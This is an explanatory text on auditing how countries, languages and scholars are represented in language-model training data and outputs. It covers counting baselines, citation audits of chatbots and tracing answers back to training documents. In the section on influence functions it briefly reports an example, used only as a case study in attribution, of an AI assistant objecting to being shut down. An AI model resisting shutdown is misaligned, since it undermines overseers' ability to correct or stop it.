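Suppose 20 of the 120 British documents on the famine each have one British and one Indian author. Fractional counting credits India with half of each, which raises its document share from 25% to 27.5%. Its token share rises more, from 11.8% to 15.4%, because the joint articles are complete texts. With full counting, 30% of the documents have an Indian author, but the countries' totals add up to 420 documents instead of 400.

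The corpus and the baseline must be counted by the same method. Comparing the fully counted 30% with a fractionally counted baseline of 40% would give India a ratio of 0.75 instead of the 0.69 that consistent counting gives. US government science statistics use fractional counts for each country's output and full counts for international collaboration, and the National Science Board's *Technical Appendix* (2025) warns that the two kinds of count are not directly comparable. The Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) reports that about 22% of science and engineering articles had authors in more than one country in 2024, up from 19% in 2012.

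### A few long documents hold much of the text

The difference between documents and tokens is especially large for PDFs, the usual format for journal articles and theses. In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026) measured 7.9 million PDFs that Common Crawl found in 2021. Common Crawl had stored only the first mebibyte (MiB, about a million bytes) of each file, but other researchers had later downloaded the complete versions, so Foppiano could see both what the crawl contained and what it had lost.

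| Group of PDFs | Share of documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 pages | 5.0% | 53.5% |
| Three pages or fewer | 46.2% | 6.5% |
| Made with TeX, common in mathematics and physics | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Made with PowerPoint | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Cut short at 1 MiB | 23.1% | 63.1% |
| Would still be cut short at 5 MiB | 5.9% | 30.2% |

Of the PDFs that contained any text, 3.02% held half of all the tokens. The Gini coefficient across documents was 0.807. Page counts from a different program showed nearly the same concentration, so the program that extracted the text did not cause it.

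If the 1,600 documents on the Bengal famine were as uneven as these PDFs, about 48 of them would hold half the text. One long book can then change a country's token share considerably. Adding a 300,000-token Indian monograph to the 400 labelled documents would raise India's from 11.8% to 19.0% but barely change its document share. An auditor should therefore check whether a result holds without the longest documents, for example by recalculating the shares many times on random samples of the slice.

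Truncation affected 23% of the documents but 63% of the text, because long documents tend to be large files. Much of what remains of a truncated file is unusable, because a program can't simply read a PDF's text up to the cut. Foppiano cut the files again at 1 MiB and ran two common text-extraction programs on the 1.2 million that both could process. One recovered 11.4% of their text and the other 1.4%. A developer relying on the crawl would have lost between 55% and 62% of the collection's text.

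The two programs also failed differently. One opened 98.9% of the truncated files but found no text in 72.4% of them, while the other failed to open 96.7%. An auditor who counts opened files could therefore record thousands of theses as present when the corpus contains none of their text.

Common Crawl raised its truncation limit to 5 MiB in March 2025. Foppiano calculates that the new limit would still truncate documents that contain 30% of the text, and that most of those documents would still yield no text. Some developers download truncated files again from the original sites. This recovered 53.5% of the truncated files for FinePDFs, a large collection of text from PDFs.

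Foppiano did not break the losses down by country or separate scholarship from other documents, so the effect on any one country's research is unknown. The size limit may be especially likely to exclude scanned works, because images take up far more bytes than text. If Indian libraries have put older research online mostly as scans, while British publishers have issued similar work as digital text, the limit would remove more of the Indian work. The study also counted words by splitting text at spaces, which works poorly for Chinese and Japanese.

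### Documents with no label

India's 25% of the labelled documents says little about the other 1,200. At one extreme, none of them is Indian, and India's share is 100 / 1,600 = 6.25%. At the other, all of them are, and the share is 1,300 / 1,600 = 81.25%. In general,

lowest possible share = labelled documents from the origin / all documents

highest possible share = (labelled documents from the origin + unlabelled documents) / all documents

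Against the baseline of 40%, India's ratio could be anywhere from 0.16 to 2.03, so we can't tell from the labels alone whether India has too few documents or too many. The gap between India's lowest and highest possible shares always equals the proportion of unlabelled documents, which is 75 percentage points here. It would be 74 points in FineWeb-CLaR, the web corpus that Al Ghussin and colleagues labelled by country.

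Many auditors leave out documents whose origin is unlabelled, which gives the right shares only if those documents have the same mix of origins as the labelled ones. Nwatu and colleagues found evidence against this assumption in their catalogue of datasets. Of its 13,462 records, 18.2% stated which country the dataset represented, or 26.0% including countries inferred from indirect evidence. Of the records without a stated country, 70.7% included English, compared with 49.9% of those with one. Leaving out the records without a stated country would therefore make English datasets look less common than they are. Nwatu and colleagues treat a low count for a country as a gap in documentation, not as proof that datasets are lacking.

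The same catalogue lists the country of the institution that produced the dataset for 98.2% of records, because computational linguistics papers print their authors' affiliations. Much of the scholarship on the Bengal famine would be harder to label by country. An auditor who finds affiliations through DOIs will mostly label articles from internationally indexed journals, so the unlabelled documents probably include more Indian work than the labelled ones.

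Checking a random sample by hand narrows the range quickly. Suppose the auditor looks up who wrote 200 of the 1,200 unlabelled documents and finds that 70 (35%) are by authors who worked in India. That implies 420 Indian documents among the unlabelled ones and 520 in total, or 32.5% of the slice, give or take about 5 points. The ratio rises from 0.63 to roughly 0.8, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 0.9. The formulas for the lowest and highest shares still apply to any sampled documents whose authors can't be found.

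To test how much errors in their topic labels mattered, Al Ghussin and colleagues changed labels at random, at the error rate human readers had found, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. Their findings about which categories had enough documents held every time, but the exact ranking of differences between places did not. An auditor could do the same with origin labels, using the error rate from a hand-checked sample.

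### Shares that rise because other sources leave

A source's share of a corpus can rise even if the source hasn't grown. The clearest example so far concerns journalism, but the arithmetic is the same for scholarship. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026), Li, Haider and colleagues published WorldStateMedia, a collection of 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets by degree of government control. They grouped the grades into two classes, controlled (such as Russia's RT) and independent (such as the BBC).

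In the English part of the collection, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in the first crawl, from 2013, and 93% in the last, from mid-2025. These figures use State Media Monitor's 2025 grades for every year. With its 2022 grades, the share rises from 33% to 82%. An important difference between the two sets is that State Media Monitor moved the agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled in 2025. The increase is about 50 percentage points with either set, so reclassification doesn't explain it.

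Most of the rise happened in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. In 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers blocking crawlers.

All state media made up 0.36% of the pages in the first crawl and 0.19% in the last. Multiplying these figures by the share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets gives about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025. A model trained on the later crawl would therefore get only a slightly higher proportion of its pages from controlled outlets, but a much lower proportion from independent public broadcasters. Li and colleagues say news pages would be a better denominator than all pages, but they did not count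 them.

Opt-outs could have a similar effect on the famine slice. If publishers blocked crawlers from half of the British and half of the American documents, India's share of the labelled documents would rise from 25% to 37%, and its ratio from 0.63 to 0.93. India would look almost fully represented even though the corpus contained no more Indian documents than before. Reporting the number of documents beside each share makes such a change easy to spot.

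Counts can mislead if an auditor ignores the total number of pages in each language. FineWeb-2 contains about 30,000 pages from state media in Uyghur and around a million in Chinese, but these make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and only 0.2% of the Chinese ones.

Repeated pages also affect the counts. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained that way performed better. When Li and colleagues kept only the latest copy of each address, the English part of their collection shrank from 79 million articles to 21 million and the rest from 39 million to 37 million. English therefore has 67% of the articles if every copy counts, but 36% if each article counts once. The 67% figure is better for estimating what a model trained on, since each copy is another pass over nearly the same text, while the 36% figure is better for measuring how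 much of the corpus's distinct writing is in English.

### How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

The famine example used published work on the topic as its baseline, but auditors can also use population, the number of people who speak a language, or the most cited work. The table below applies each baseline to an invented corpus in which 4% of the social science came from India.

| Baseline | India's share of the baseline | Representation ratio |
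|---|---|---|
| World population | About 18% | 0.22 |
| English speakers | 10%, for illustration | 0.40 |
| All science and engineering articles, 2023 | 7.0% | 0.57 |
| Social science articles, 2023 | 2.4% | 1.7 |
| Most cited 1% of social science articles | About 1.8% | 2.2 |

The same corpus heavily under-represents India against the first baseline and heavily over-represents it against the last. The publication figures come from *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*, a report by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. India has 228,174 of the world's 3,275,079 articles for 2023. Social science makes up 1.83% of India's articles and 5.32% of the world's, so India has about 4,200 of the world's 174,000 social science articles. The figure for cited work is rougher because it relies on a full-counting estimate that 0.77% of India's social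 science articles from 2022 were among the most cited 1%.

Using highly cited work as the baseline has the opposite effect for China. China had about 7.8% of social science articles in 2023, and 3.3% of its 2022 articles were among the most cited 1%. It would therefore have roughly a quarter of the highly cited work. A corpus with 15% of its social science from China would have a ratio of 1.9 against published work and about 0.6 against highly cited work.

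A baseline for a whole field can also be badly wrong for one topic. Scholars in India write more about Bengal than about most subjects. India accounts for 25% of the famine documents in the corpus, and dividing that by its 2.4% share of world social science would give a ratio above 10. That ratio would suggest Indian work is overrepresented, even though it makes up a smaller share of the corpus's famine documents than of the published scholarship on the famine.

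The baseline should also cover the same publication years as the corpus, in the same proportions, because countries' shares of output change. The United States produced 28% of the world's science and engineering articles in 2002 and 12% in 2024, while China's share rose from 6% to 31%. If 20% of the scientific articles in a corpus were American, the ratio would be 0.7 against 2002 output and 1.7 against 2024 output.

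Published work is hard to count. NCSES uses Scopus, which requires English abstracts. The National Science Board says this requirement causes an undercount of work from non-English-speaking countries, by an amount nobody can measure, and that the bias is larger in the social sciences than in physics or engineering. An English-only corpus leaves out much of the same work, so the ratio can look healthy because that work is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose scholars have published 1,000 works on the famine, 400 of them Indian, and a database lists 210 of the Indian works and 540 of the other 600. Using the database as the baseline lowers India's share of it from 40% to 28% and raises India's document ratio from 0.63 to 0.89.

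Quality rules can also change the baseline. NCSES removes journals and conference papers that appear to lack proper peer review. According to its *Technical Appendix*, this cut India's total for 2008 to 2023 by 13.1%, China's by 7.0%, the United Kingdom's by 1.7% and the United States' by 1.5%. The removal therefore reduced India's output relative to America's by about 12%. If an auditor filters the baseline this way but leaves the same journals in the topic slice, India will look better represented than it is.

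Linguistic origin has a similar range of baselines. *Dataset Geography* (2021) compares the places mentioned in datasets with where speakers of the language live. In one Swahili dataset, only about 17% of the people, places and other named things belonged to the countries where Swahili is widely spoken. Comparing with speakers gives small languages very little weight. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) uses a formula that allows for intermediate positions:

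weight of a language ∝ (number of speakers)^τ

With τ = 1, each speaker counts equally, and with τ = 0, each of the world's roughly 6,500 languages counts equally. If a corpus contains two languages, one with 100 million speakers and the other with 1 million, and the smaller language has 5% of the text, the ratio of that language's text share to its baseline share is 5.0 with τ = 1, 0.55 with τ = 0.5 and 0.10 with τ = 0.

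Any choice of baseline is partly a judgement about what proper representation would be, as *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) observes about using English speakers as a baseline. Comparing a collection with several baselines can still show where an imbalance arises. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) compared the countries of people whose tweets appear in collections of hateful tweets with those of Twitter users, social media users and everyone who speaks the language. A gap between the collection and Twitter users suggests that the imbalance comes from how researchers chose the tweets, while a gap between Twitter users and all speakers existed before the tweets were collected.

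For scholarship, the ratio against population is the product of two others:

(corpus share / population share) = (published share / population share) × (corpus share / published share)

In the hypothetical corpus with 4% of its social science from India, this gives 0.22 = 0.13 × 1.7. The whole shortfall relative to India's share of population arises before the developer collects any text, from how much researchers in India publish in social science and how much of that work Scopus indexes.

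## Which scholars and works models name

Few developers publish their corpora, but anyone can ask a chatbot for the leading works on a subject and record what it names. Several research groups have done this with thousands of prompts. Such an audit shows whose work users hear about, but it is harder to tell whether a skewed list comes from the training text, the wording of the request or the fame of the works.

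### From a prompt to a representation ratio

An auditor writes prompts, such as a request for ten books and articles on land reform in Brazil, and sends each one several times because a model's answers vary. Web search has to be off to find out what the model learned in training. The auditor then looks up every reference in a bibliographic database, because models often make up references. The auditor can then label the origins of the references that exist and calculate representation ratios, as with documents in a corpus. The procedure also works for lists of experts or universities.

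Checking whether references exist can introduce bias. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) compared references with three databases and scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. A score of 80 or more counted as a confirmed match. When another model searched the web for 75 of the references that had failed, it found that 8 existed. An article that none of the databases lists would always fail, however accurately a model cited it. In an audit of scholarship on Brazilian land reform, some references that seem invented could be real articles in Portuguese, so the auditor should also search Brazilian library catalogues.

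### Free papers and famous papers

Naser's audit, from March 2026, covered ten models, mostly small or mid-priced ones, and 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language technology and AI. The models produced 69,557 references, of which 40,529 were confirmed matches. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | References not confirmed | Open-access share of confirmed references | Median citations of confirmed references |
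|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 91.8% | 1,036 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 90.0% | 1,132 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 85.8% | 668 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 77.5% | 743 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 78.4% | 359 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 77.3% | 362 |

Across all ten models, open-access works made up 77.3% to 91.8% of the confirmed references, which Naser compares with 50% to 55% of the published literature. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the four fields. Naser suggests that the models cite so many open-access papers because their training data contains more of them. The models that invented the fewest references also cited the most open-access work, which fits this explanation, although Naser says the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

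Other explanations are possible. Naser's prompts asked for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic or for the most significant recent advances, so a good answer would mostly cite highly cited work. Highly cited papers are also more likely to be free, partly because free papers attract more readers. A model trained on every published paper could therefore cite mostly open-access work by naming famous papers. The baseline is also too rough to measure the size of the effect. Naser gives no source for it and applies the same range to all four fields, although researchers in language technology post most of their papers online for free.

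Some of the references may not come from the models' memory, because in one part of the experiment Naser gave the models a list of papers and asked them to choose five. The totals probably include these choices, since the models made errors at rates of 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for older classics when they recalled papers unaided, both well above the overall rate of 41.7%. If so, the open-access share partly reflects which papers were on the lists.

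Fame doesn't explain all the differences between models. GPT-4o-mini's references had more citations than DeepSeek V3.1's but were less often open access. To separate the effect of fame from that of access, an auditor could compare each named paper with others from the same field and year that have about as many citations. If the named papers were still more likely to be open access, that would be much better evidence that access to the text matters.

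### Comparing models with human authors

The evidence that models prefer highly cited work is stronger when their suggestions are compared with what human authors cited. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) took 166 machine-learning papers that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, hid the references in each introduction, and had GPT-4 suggest replacements. About 64% of its suggestions existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the human references. The gap remained after the team accounted for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

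In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) describe a larger experiment. They gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers from many fields and asked for relevant references, without mentioning importance. Only about 43% of the nearly 275,000 suggestions matched a real work. Of those, about 90% were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate for the papers' own references.

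A model could appear to prefer famous papers because it reproduces their titles correctly and garbles the rest. To test this, the team compared the model's suggestions that really existed for each paper with an equal number of that paper's most cited human references. The model's suggestions still had more citations. But in the earlier experiment, GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a nonexistent paper where human authors had cited a little-known one. An auditor who discards invented references therefore loses many of the model's attempts to cite little-known work. If most Brazilian studies of land reform have few citations, discarding invented references would be enough to make them scarce in the results.

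Models may also cite some scholars whom human authors overlook. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models replace citations in 1,746 papers on language technology. The models cited popular and older papers too often, but they also cited more people outside the original authors' circle of collaborators. This could benefit researchers without connections to the leading groups, provided their work was already well known.

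None of these three studies reports results by country, and a preference for highly cited work affects countries differently. By the US government's figures for recent social science, a model that named only the most cited 1% of articles would reduce India's share by about a quarter and more than triple China's. Naming older famous works would increase the American share, because the United States used to produce a much larger share of the world's research.

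### How the prompt changes who appears

Three audits titled *Whose Name Comes Up?* asked models to recommend scholars. The first, by Barolo and colleagues, covered physicists and found many invented names and too many researchers whose names suggested they were White. The second, by Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), extended the work on physics to 22 models and tested ways users might change the results, including web search.

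The third audit, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), tested how language and location affect which scholars 43 models name in biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology and sociology. Each prompt gave the model a role, such as a PhD student in Ecuador looking for an adviser, and asked for one, five or ten professors. The roles were set in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa, and the prompts were in English, Spanish or German. The team repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 928,800 queries, and checked the names against a database of 6.7 million scholars.

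They then calculated how much of the variation in the results came from each part of the prompt. Location accounted for 31% of the variation in how many different countries the scholars came from and how evenly they were spread among them, and 22% of the variation in whether scholars worked in the country the prompt mentioned. Compared with a prompt set in Germany, one set in Japan raised the proportion who worked in the mentioned country by about 18 percentage points, and one set in Ecuador lowered it by about 30. Language had almost no effect on any measure.

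This makes it less likely that English prompts alone explain why a chatbot names mostly American scholars. But all three languages are European and have a lot of text online, so the result may not apply to Hausa or Bengali. The analysis also estimated a separate average effect for each part of the prompt. If Spanish made a difference only when the student was in Ecuador, the average across all five countries could hide it.

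The low figure for Ecuador is also hard to interpret. The models may be able to name few scholars there, or they may have treated study abroad as an option for an Ecuadorian student. Ecuador has far fewer professors than Germany in most fields. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues compared the recommended scholars with the wider population by gender, ethnicity, publications and citations, but not by country, so their results don't show whether scholars in Ecuador are underrepresented.

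### Coauthors and regions

Another way to test what models know about scholars is to ask who has worked with them. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, chose 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight world regions, about half of them highly cited and half much less so. They asked three models to list each person's coauthors and calculated the share of real coauthors whose surnames appeared in the answer:

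| Model | Highly cited researchers | Less cited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.49 | 0.32 |

These scores use OpenAlex as the record of who worked with whom. They are generous because a surname only had to be similar to a real one, so "Wong" could match "Wang". Under a stricter rule, DeepSeek's scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10, and the relative gap grew.

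The results by region are less clear. With coauthor lists from OpenAlex, DeepSeek and Mixtral did significantly better on highly cited researchers than on less cited ones in every region. With lists from Google Scholar, the gap was no longer significant for DeepSeek in Sub-Saharan Africa or for Mixtral in North Africa. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest that the training data covers less cited researchers from these regions relatively well.

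A small gap could also mean that a model knows little about the region's most cited researchers, or that those researchers are less famous than their counterparts elsewhere. The team also removed answers in which a model declined to respond or gave a list the records didn't support. If that happened more often with less cited African researchers, the remaining answers would overstate the model's performance. Llama showed almost no gap in Europe either, where a shortage of digitised scholarship is an unlikely explanation. Citation counts had a much more consistent effect than region in this study.

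### India's score of zero

Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, examined which universities models recommend to students. They invented 360 students from 40 countries and had each ask for three universities with suitable master's programmes. Three small models, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, gave 52% to 80% of their recommendations to institutions in the United States and the United Kingdom, while India scored zero with all three.

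The score combines two measures:

country score = √(breadth × reputation)

Breadth is the share of a country's universities that the model named, divided by that country's share of all universities in the QS World University Rankings, capped at 1. Reputation is the average standing of the named universities within their own country, from 0 for the lowest-ranked to 1 for the highest. The formula multiplies the two, so the score is zero if either is zero.

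The ranking included about 46 Indian universities. Gemma and Mistral named none of them, but Llama evidently named one, since its share was 0.0217, or 1/46. That gave India a breadth of 0.0217 / 0.0306 = 0.71. The reputation part of the score was zero, apparently because the university was at the bottom of the Indian list. If Llama had named two leading Indian universities, the score would have been close to 1. The same measure gave Germany and Australia zero with Gemma, so a zero doesn't always mean that a country is poorly represented in training data.

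Only one of the 481 different universities Llama named was Indian. Asking for universities within reach of the student's home region did not raise India's score, and it reduced Llama's scores for Germany and Japan to zero. Global rank doesn't seem to fully explain India's score. In the 2024 QS ranking, the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay was 149th, ahead of the University of Cape Town at 173rd, yet every model named several South African universities. An auditor should check whether the software recognised short names such as "IIT Bombay" before concluding that the models left out Indian universities. Even a correct score of zero would only describe the advice models give students, and a model could still cite a great deal of Indian research.

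### The study that found no country disparity

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, tested directly whether models favour scholars from richer countries and found no significant evidence that they do. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four fields: machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. They repeated the requests at three times of day. For comparison, they compiled their own lists of the same length for each field by sorting by citation count and then selecting by hand.

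All three models recommended a slightly higher proportion of scholars from developing countries than the comparison lists contained, but the differences were not statistically significant. Tian and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to reduce bias, but did not test this. They also found no significant difference by gender or race.

This finding deserves as much weight as those that show a skew. Unlike the experiments on citation counts, the study measured country, and unlike the coauthor study, it compared the mix of countries with a baseline. It also included a model from outside the United States. If models discounted scholars from poorer countries regardless of their achievements, the penalty should appear in a comparison between two groups of prominent people.

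The study's baseline is the best-known AI researchers, most of whom may work in rich countries. A model that reproduced this pattern exactly would show no disparity, so we can't tell from the study whether models name too few scholars from developing countries compared with everyone who publishes in the field. Tian and colleagues also treated recommended articles with fewer than 100 citations as false, which removed little-known work from the models' lists before the comparison.

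The lists were also short. If 10 of the 50 scholars in a field's comparison list worked in developing countries and only 4 of a model's 50 did, the difference would not be significant in an ordinary chi-squared test. Tian and colleagues classified countries with a "very high" Human Development Index score as developed. China falls just below that level, so its many prominent AI researchers count as coming from a developing country. The finding could hold for China but not for Nigeria or Bolivia, or for computer science but not for history.

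Different baselines also explain why two studies seem to disagree about citation counts. Tian and colleagues found that the papers the models recommended had fewer citations on average than those in the comparison lists, while Algaba and colleagues found that models cite more famous work than human authors do. The papers a model picks can be more famous than those in an ordinary reference list but less famous than those in a list of a field's most cited papers.

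### How much fame can explain

Fame can produce a large geographic gap in which works a model names, even if a scholar's location has no direct effect. Suppose there are 500 American and 500 Brazilian works on land reform, and 250 of the American works but only 50 of the Brazilian ones are highly cited. If a model names 15% of the highly cited works and 1% of the others from either country, it will name 40 American works and 12 Brazilian ones.

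Fame probably explains much of the geographic pattern. Citation counts strongly affect which papers and coauthors models can name, and Tian and colleagues found no country disparity when they compared prominent scholars with one another. But the location in a prompt also changes whom models recommend, and global rank doesn't account for the difference between Indian and South African universities. None of these audits compares equally cited works from different countries, so they can't show how much of the pattern has other causes.

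Even that comparison could hide part of the problem, because citation counts also have a geographic bias. A database that lists few Portuguese journals misses many of the citations that Brazilian historians receive from one another, and an English-only corpus leaves out the same journals and their bibliographies. As a result, the historians look obscure in the database and are hard for the model to recall. An auditor who matched works by citation count would attribute the gap to fame when the missing journals had caused it. Auditors should therefore report the gap both before and after matching, and count citations in Portuguese sources where possible.

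Changing only the names or affiliations on a work could test whether a model reacts to origin itself. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) did this for gender. It gave four models a paper's abstract and a list of its real references, with the authors' names replaced by invented ones. The same reference appeared sometimes with men's names and sometimes with women's. GPT-4o favoured references with men's names when one gender was in the minority, but no model showed a significant preference when the genders were equally represented. An auditor could instead give the same works Brazilian and American affiliations. Any consistent difference would then come from the affiliation, but the test would only show how models choose from a list, not which works they can recall.

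### What a named source reveals

When a model gives a work's author, title and year correctly without web search, those details were almost certainly in its training data. A reference is more likely to be real if the model gives it repeatedly. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once.

A model may name a work it never trained on. Kalhor and Mashhadi point out that the same bibliographic entry can appear in the reference lists of many papers, which repeatedly exposes a model to the names of highly cited authors. If hundreds of free articles cite an American book that exists only in print, a model can name that book. So a list full of American authors doesn't prove that the corpus contains mostly American texts.

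A reference also does not show where the rest of an answer came from. In the experiment with 166 machine-learning papers, human authors had written the sentences, and GPT-4 only supplied references. Only about 7% of its suggestions matched the original reference, but many of the others were real papers on related subjects. A model can evidently find a plausible reference for a claim that came from somewhere else, and it may do the same for claims in its own answers.

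A work can also influence an answer that doesn't name it. A model might explain the politics of Brazil's 1964 Land Statute with an argument it learned from a Portuguese thesis, then cite a better-known American book. An audit of outputs would count the American book. Finding the thesis would require tracing the answer back to individual training documents.

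## Tracing answers to sources and retraining on different ones

Researchers have two ways to investigate why a model gives a particular answer. In training-data attribution, they start from an answer and try to identify which training documents contributed to it. In retraining experiments, they train models on different texts and compare the answers. Attribution works on an existing model, but most of its results are estimates. Retraining gives better evidence of cause and effect, but it costs so much that researchers have mostly done it with small models or small amounts of text.

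### Matching exact phrases

The simplest form of tracing is to check whether phrases from an answer appear word for word in the training data. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced the infini-gram search engine, which does this quickly with a sorted index. The index treats every position in the corpus as the start of an entry and sorts the entries alphabetically, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to one another. A search that halves the remaining list at each step can find them among 4.6 trillion entries in about 42 steps.

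*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used such an index to trace answers from Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, through all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer, each within a single sentence, that occur in the data. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words. It keeps up to 23 stretches for an answer of average length (458 tokens). It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more, and ranks them by the words they share with the question and answer. The search takes an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

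Most of the web documents include their original URL, so an auditor could label the origin of each match. But Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer and may not support it. Many pages may contain the same phrase about the concentration of land ownership, and the model could have learned it from any of them or put it together independently.

Exact matching also can't match text across languages. If a model learned an argument about Brazil's 1964 Land Statute from a Portuguese thesis and repeated it in English, the tool would return only English pages. An audit that used this method on English answers would therefore credit English-language sources almost every time.

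In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) compared answers with patterns in the pretraining data instead of looking for copied phrases. They asked an earlier Olmo model about food and clothing in 110 cultures and developed a method for judging which answers came from memorised associations. The model gave more of these answers for cultures that appear often in the data, and none for some rare cultures. It also tended to name extremely common items whatever the culture, which resembles the preference for famous papers found in citation audits. The analysis covers a single model and doesn't change its training data, so it can't establish that frequency is the cause.

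### The influence of a single document

An influence function estimates how much one training document affected the probability of one answer. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the document, but doing this for every document in C4 would take 365 million training runs. Influence functions, which come from statistical work in the 1970s, estimate the result from a single trained model:

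influence(document, answer) = g(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(document)

The two g terms are gradients. A gradient lists, for each of the model's parameters, the rate at which −log p of a text would change if that parameter increased slightly. The document's gradient therefore describes how training on it changes the parameters, and the answer's gradient describes which parameter changes would make the answer more or less likely.

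H, the Hessian, is a square table of numbers that describes how the average training loss (the quantity that training lowers) curves around the model's final parameters. Multiplying the document's push by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives an estimate of how far the parameters moved. They move less in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving far would worsen the model's predictions of other texts. The ᵀ turns the answer's gradient into a row, so that the product is a single number. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses a sign convention in which a positive score means that removing the document would make the answer less likely.

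Suppose a model has two parameters, H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the answer's gradient is (2, 1). Document A's gradient is (3, 0), and document B's is (1, 3).

| | Calculation | Influence | Without H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | (2 × 3)/4 + (1 × 0)/1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Document B | (2 × 1)/4 + (1 × 3)/1 | 3.5 | 5 |

B has more than twice the influence of A, but leaving out H would put A first. Nobody can calculate H exactly for a large model, because with 8 billion parameters it would have 64 quintillion entries.

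Researchers therefore approximate it. The crudest method, GradSim, leaves H out and compares the gradients directly. K-FAC approximates H for each layer of the model from smaller tables. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a refined version, EK-FAC, on models with up to 52 billion parameters. However, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus and included only some of each model's layers.

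In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all of C4 for text that influenced the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 and estimates H from the compressed gradients. The compressed gradients for C4 still contain about 24 trillion numbers, and producing them takes roughly as much computation as training on the corpus once. The Olmo 3 corpus is about 37 times as large as C4.

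### Whether influence functions find the right documents

An influence score compares gradients instead of words, so unlike a phrase search, it can connect a Portuguese document to an English answer. This ability seems to depend on model size. Grosse and colleagues traced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words with the answer but had little to do with it. In the 52-billion-parameter model, they shared its theme. One was a scene from a novel in which a computer pleads with its crew. But influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases, so even large models may fail to connect two statements of the same idea.

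Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. They compared it with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to answer correctly after one more training step on them. Many of these passages didn't contain the fact and only reinforced answers the model already tended to give for certain names or relationships. The difference shrank as models grew and trained on more text. In an audit of land reform, the texts that state a historian's argument could therefore come from different countries than the texts that lead the model to repeat it.

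Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test, using facts whose source texts they knew. They trained small models with and without the sentences that linked two names, such as Paris and France, and kept only the facts that a model learned with those sentences but not without them. They then checked whether three influence methods ranked such sentences near the top. For a model trained on text from Common Corpus, at most 35% of the top ten results linked the two names, and for one trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top results contained only one of the names. The methods did much better on one grammatical pattern, where up to 86% of the top results were sentences of the right kind.

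Removing the relevant sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus only from 20.5% to 17.3%. A model can therefore get some facts right without training on any sentence that states them, and for those facts there may be no single source to find. The whole project used 1,730 GPU hours, although its largest training set had only 5.6 billion tokens and the methods searched samples of about five million sentences.

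Repetition causes further errors. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests attribution methods on invented facts, so that the documents stating them are the only possible source. Redundant documents and distractors both made the methods less accurate. Well-known scholarly arguments are highly redundant, since many texts restate them. If 200 documents make the same argument, removing any one barely changes the model's answer, so each may have almost no influence even though the model would never have learned the argument if all 200 were missing.

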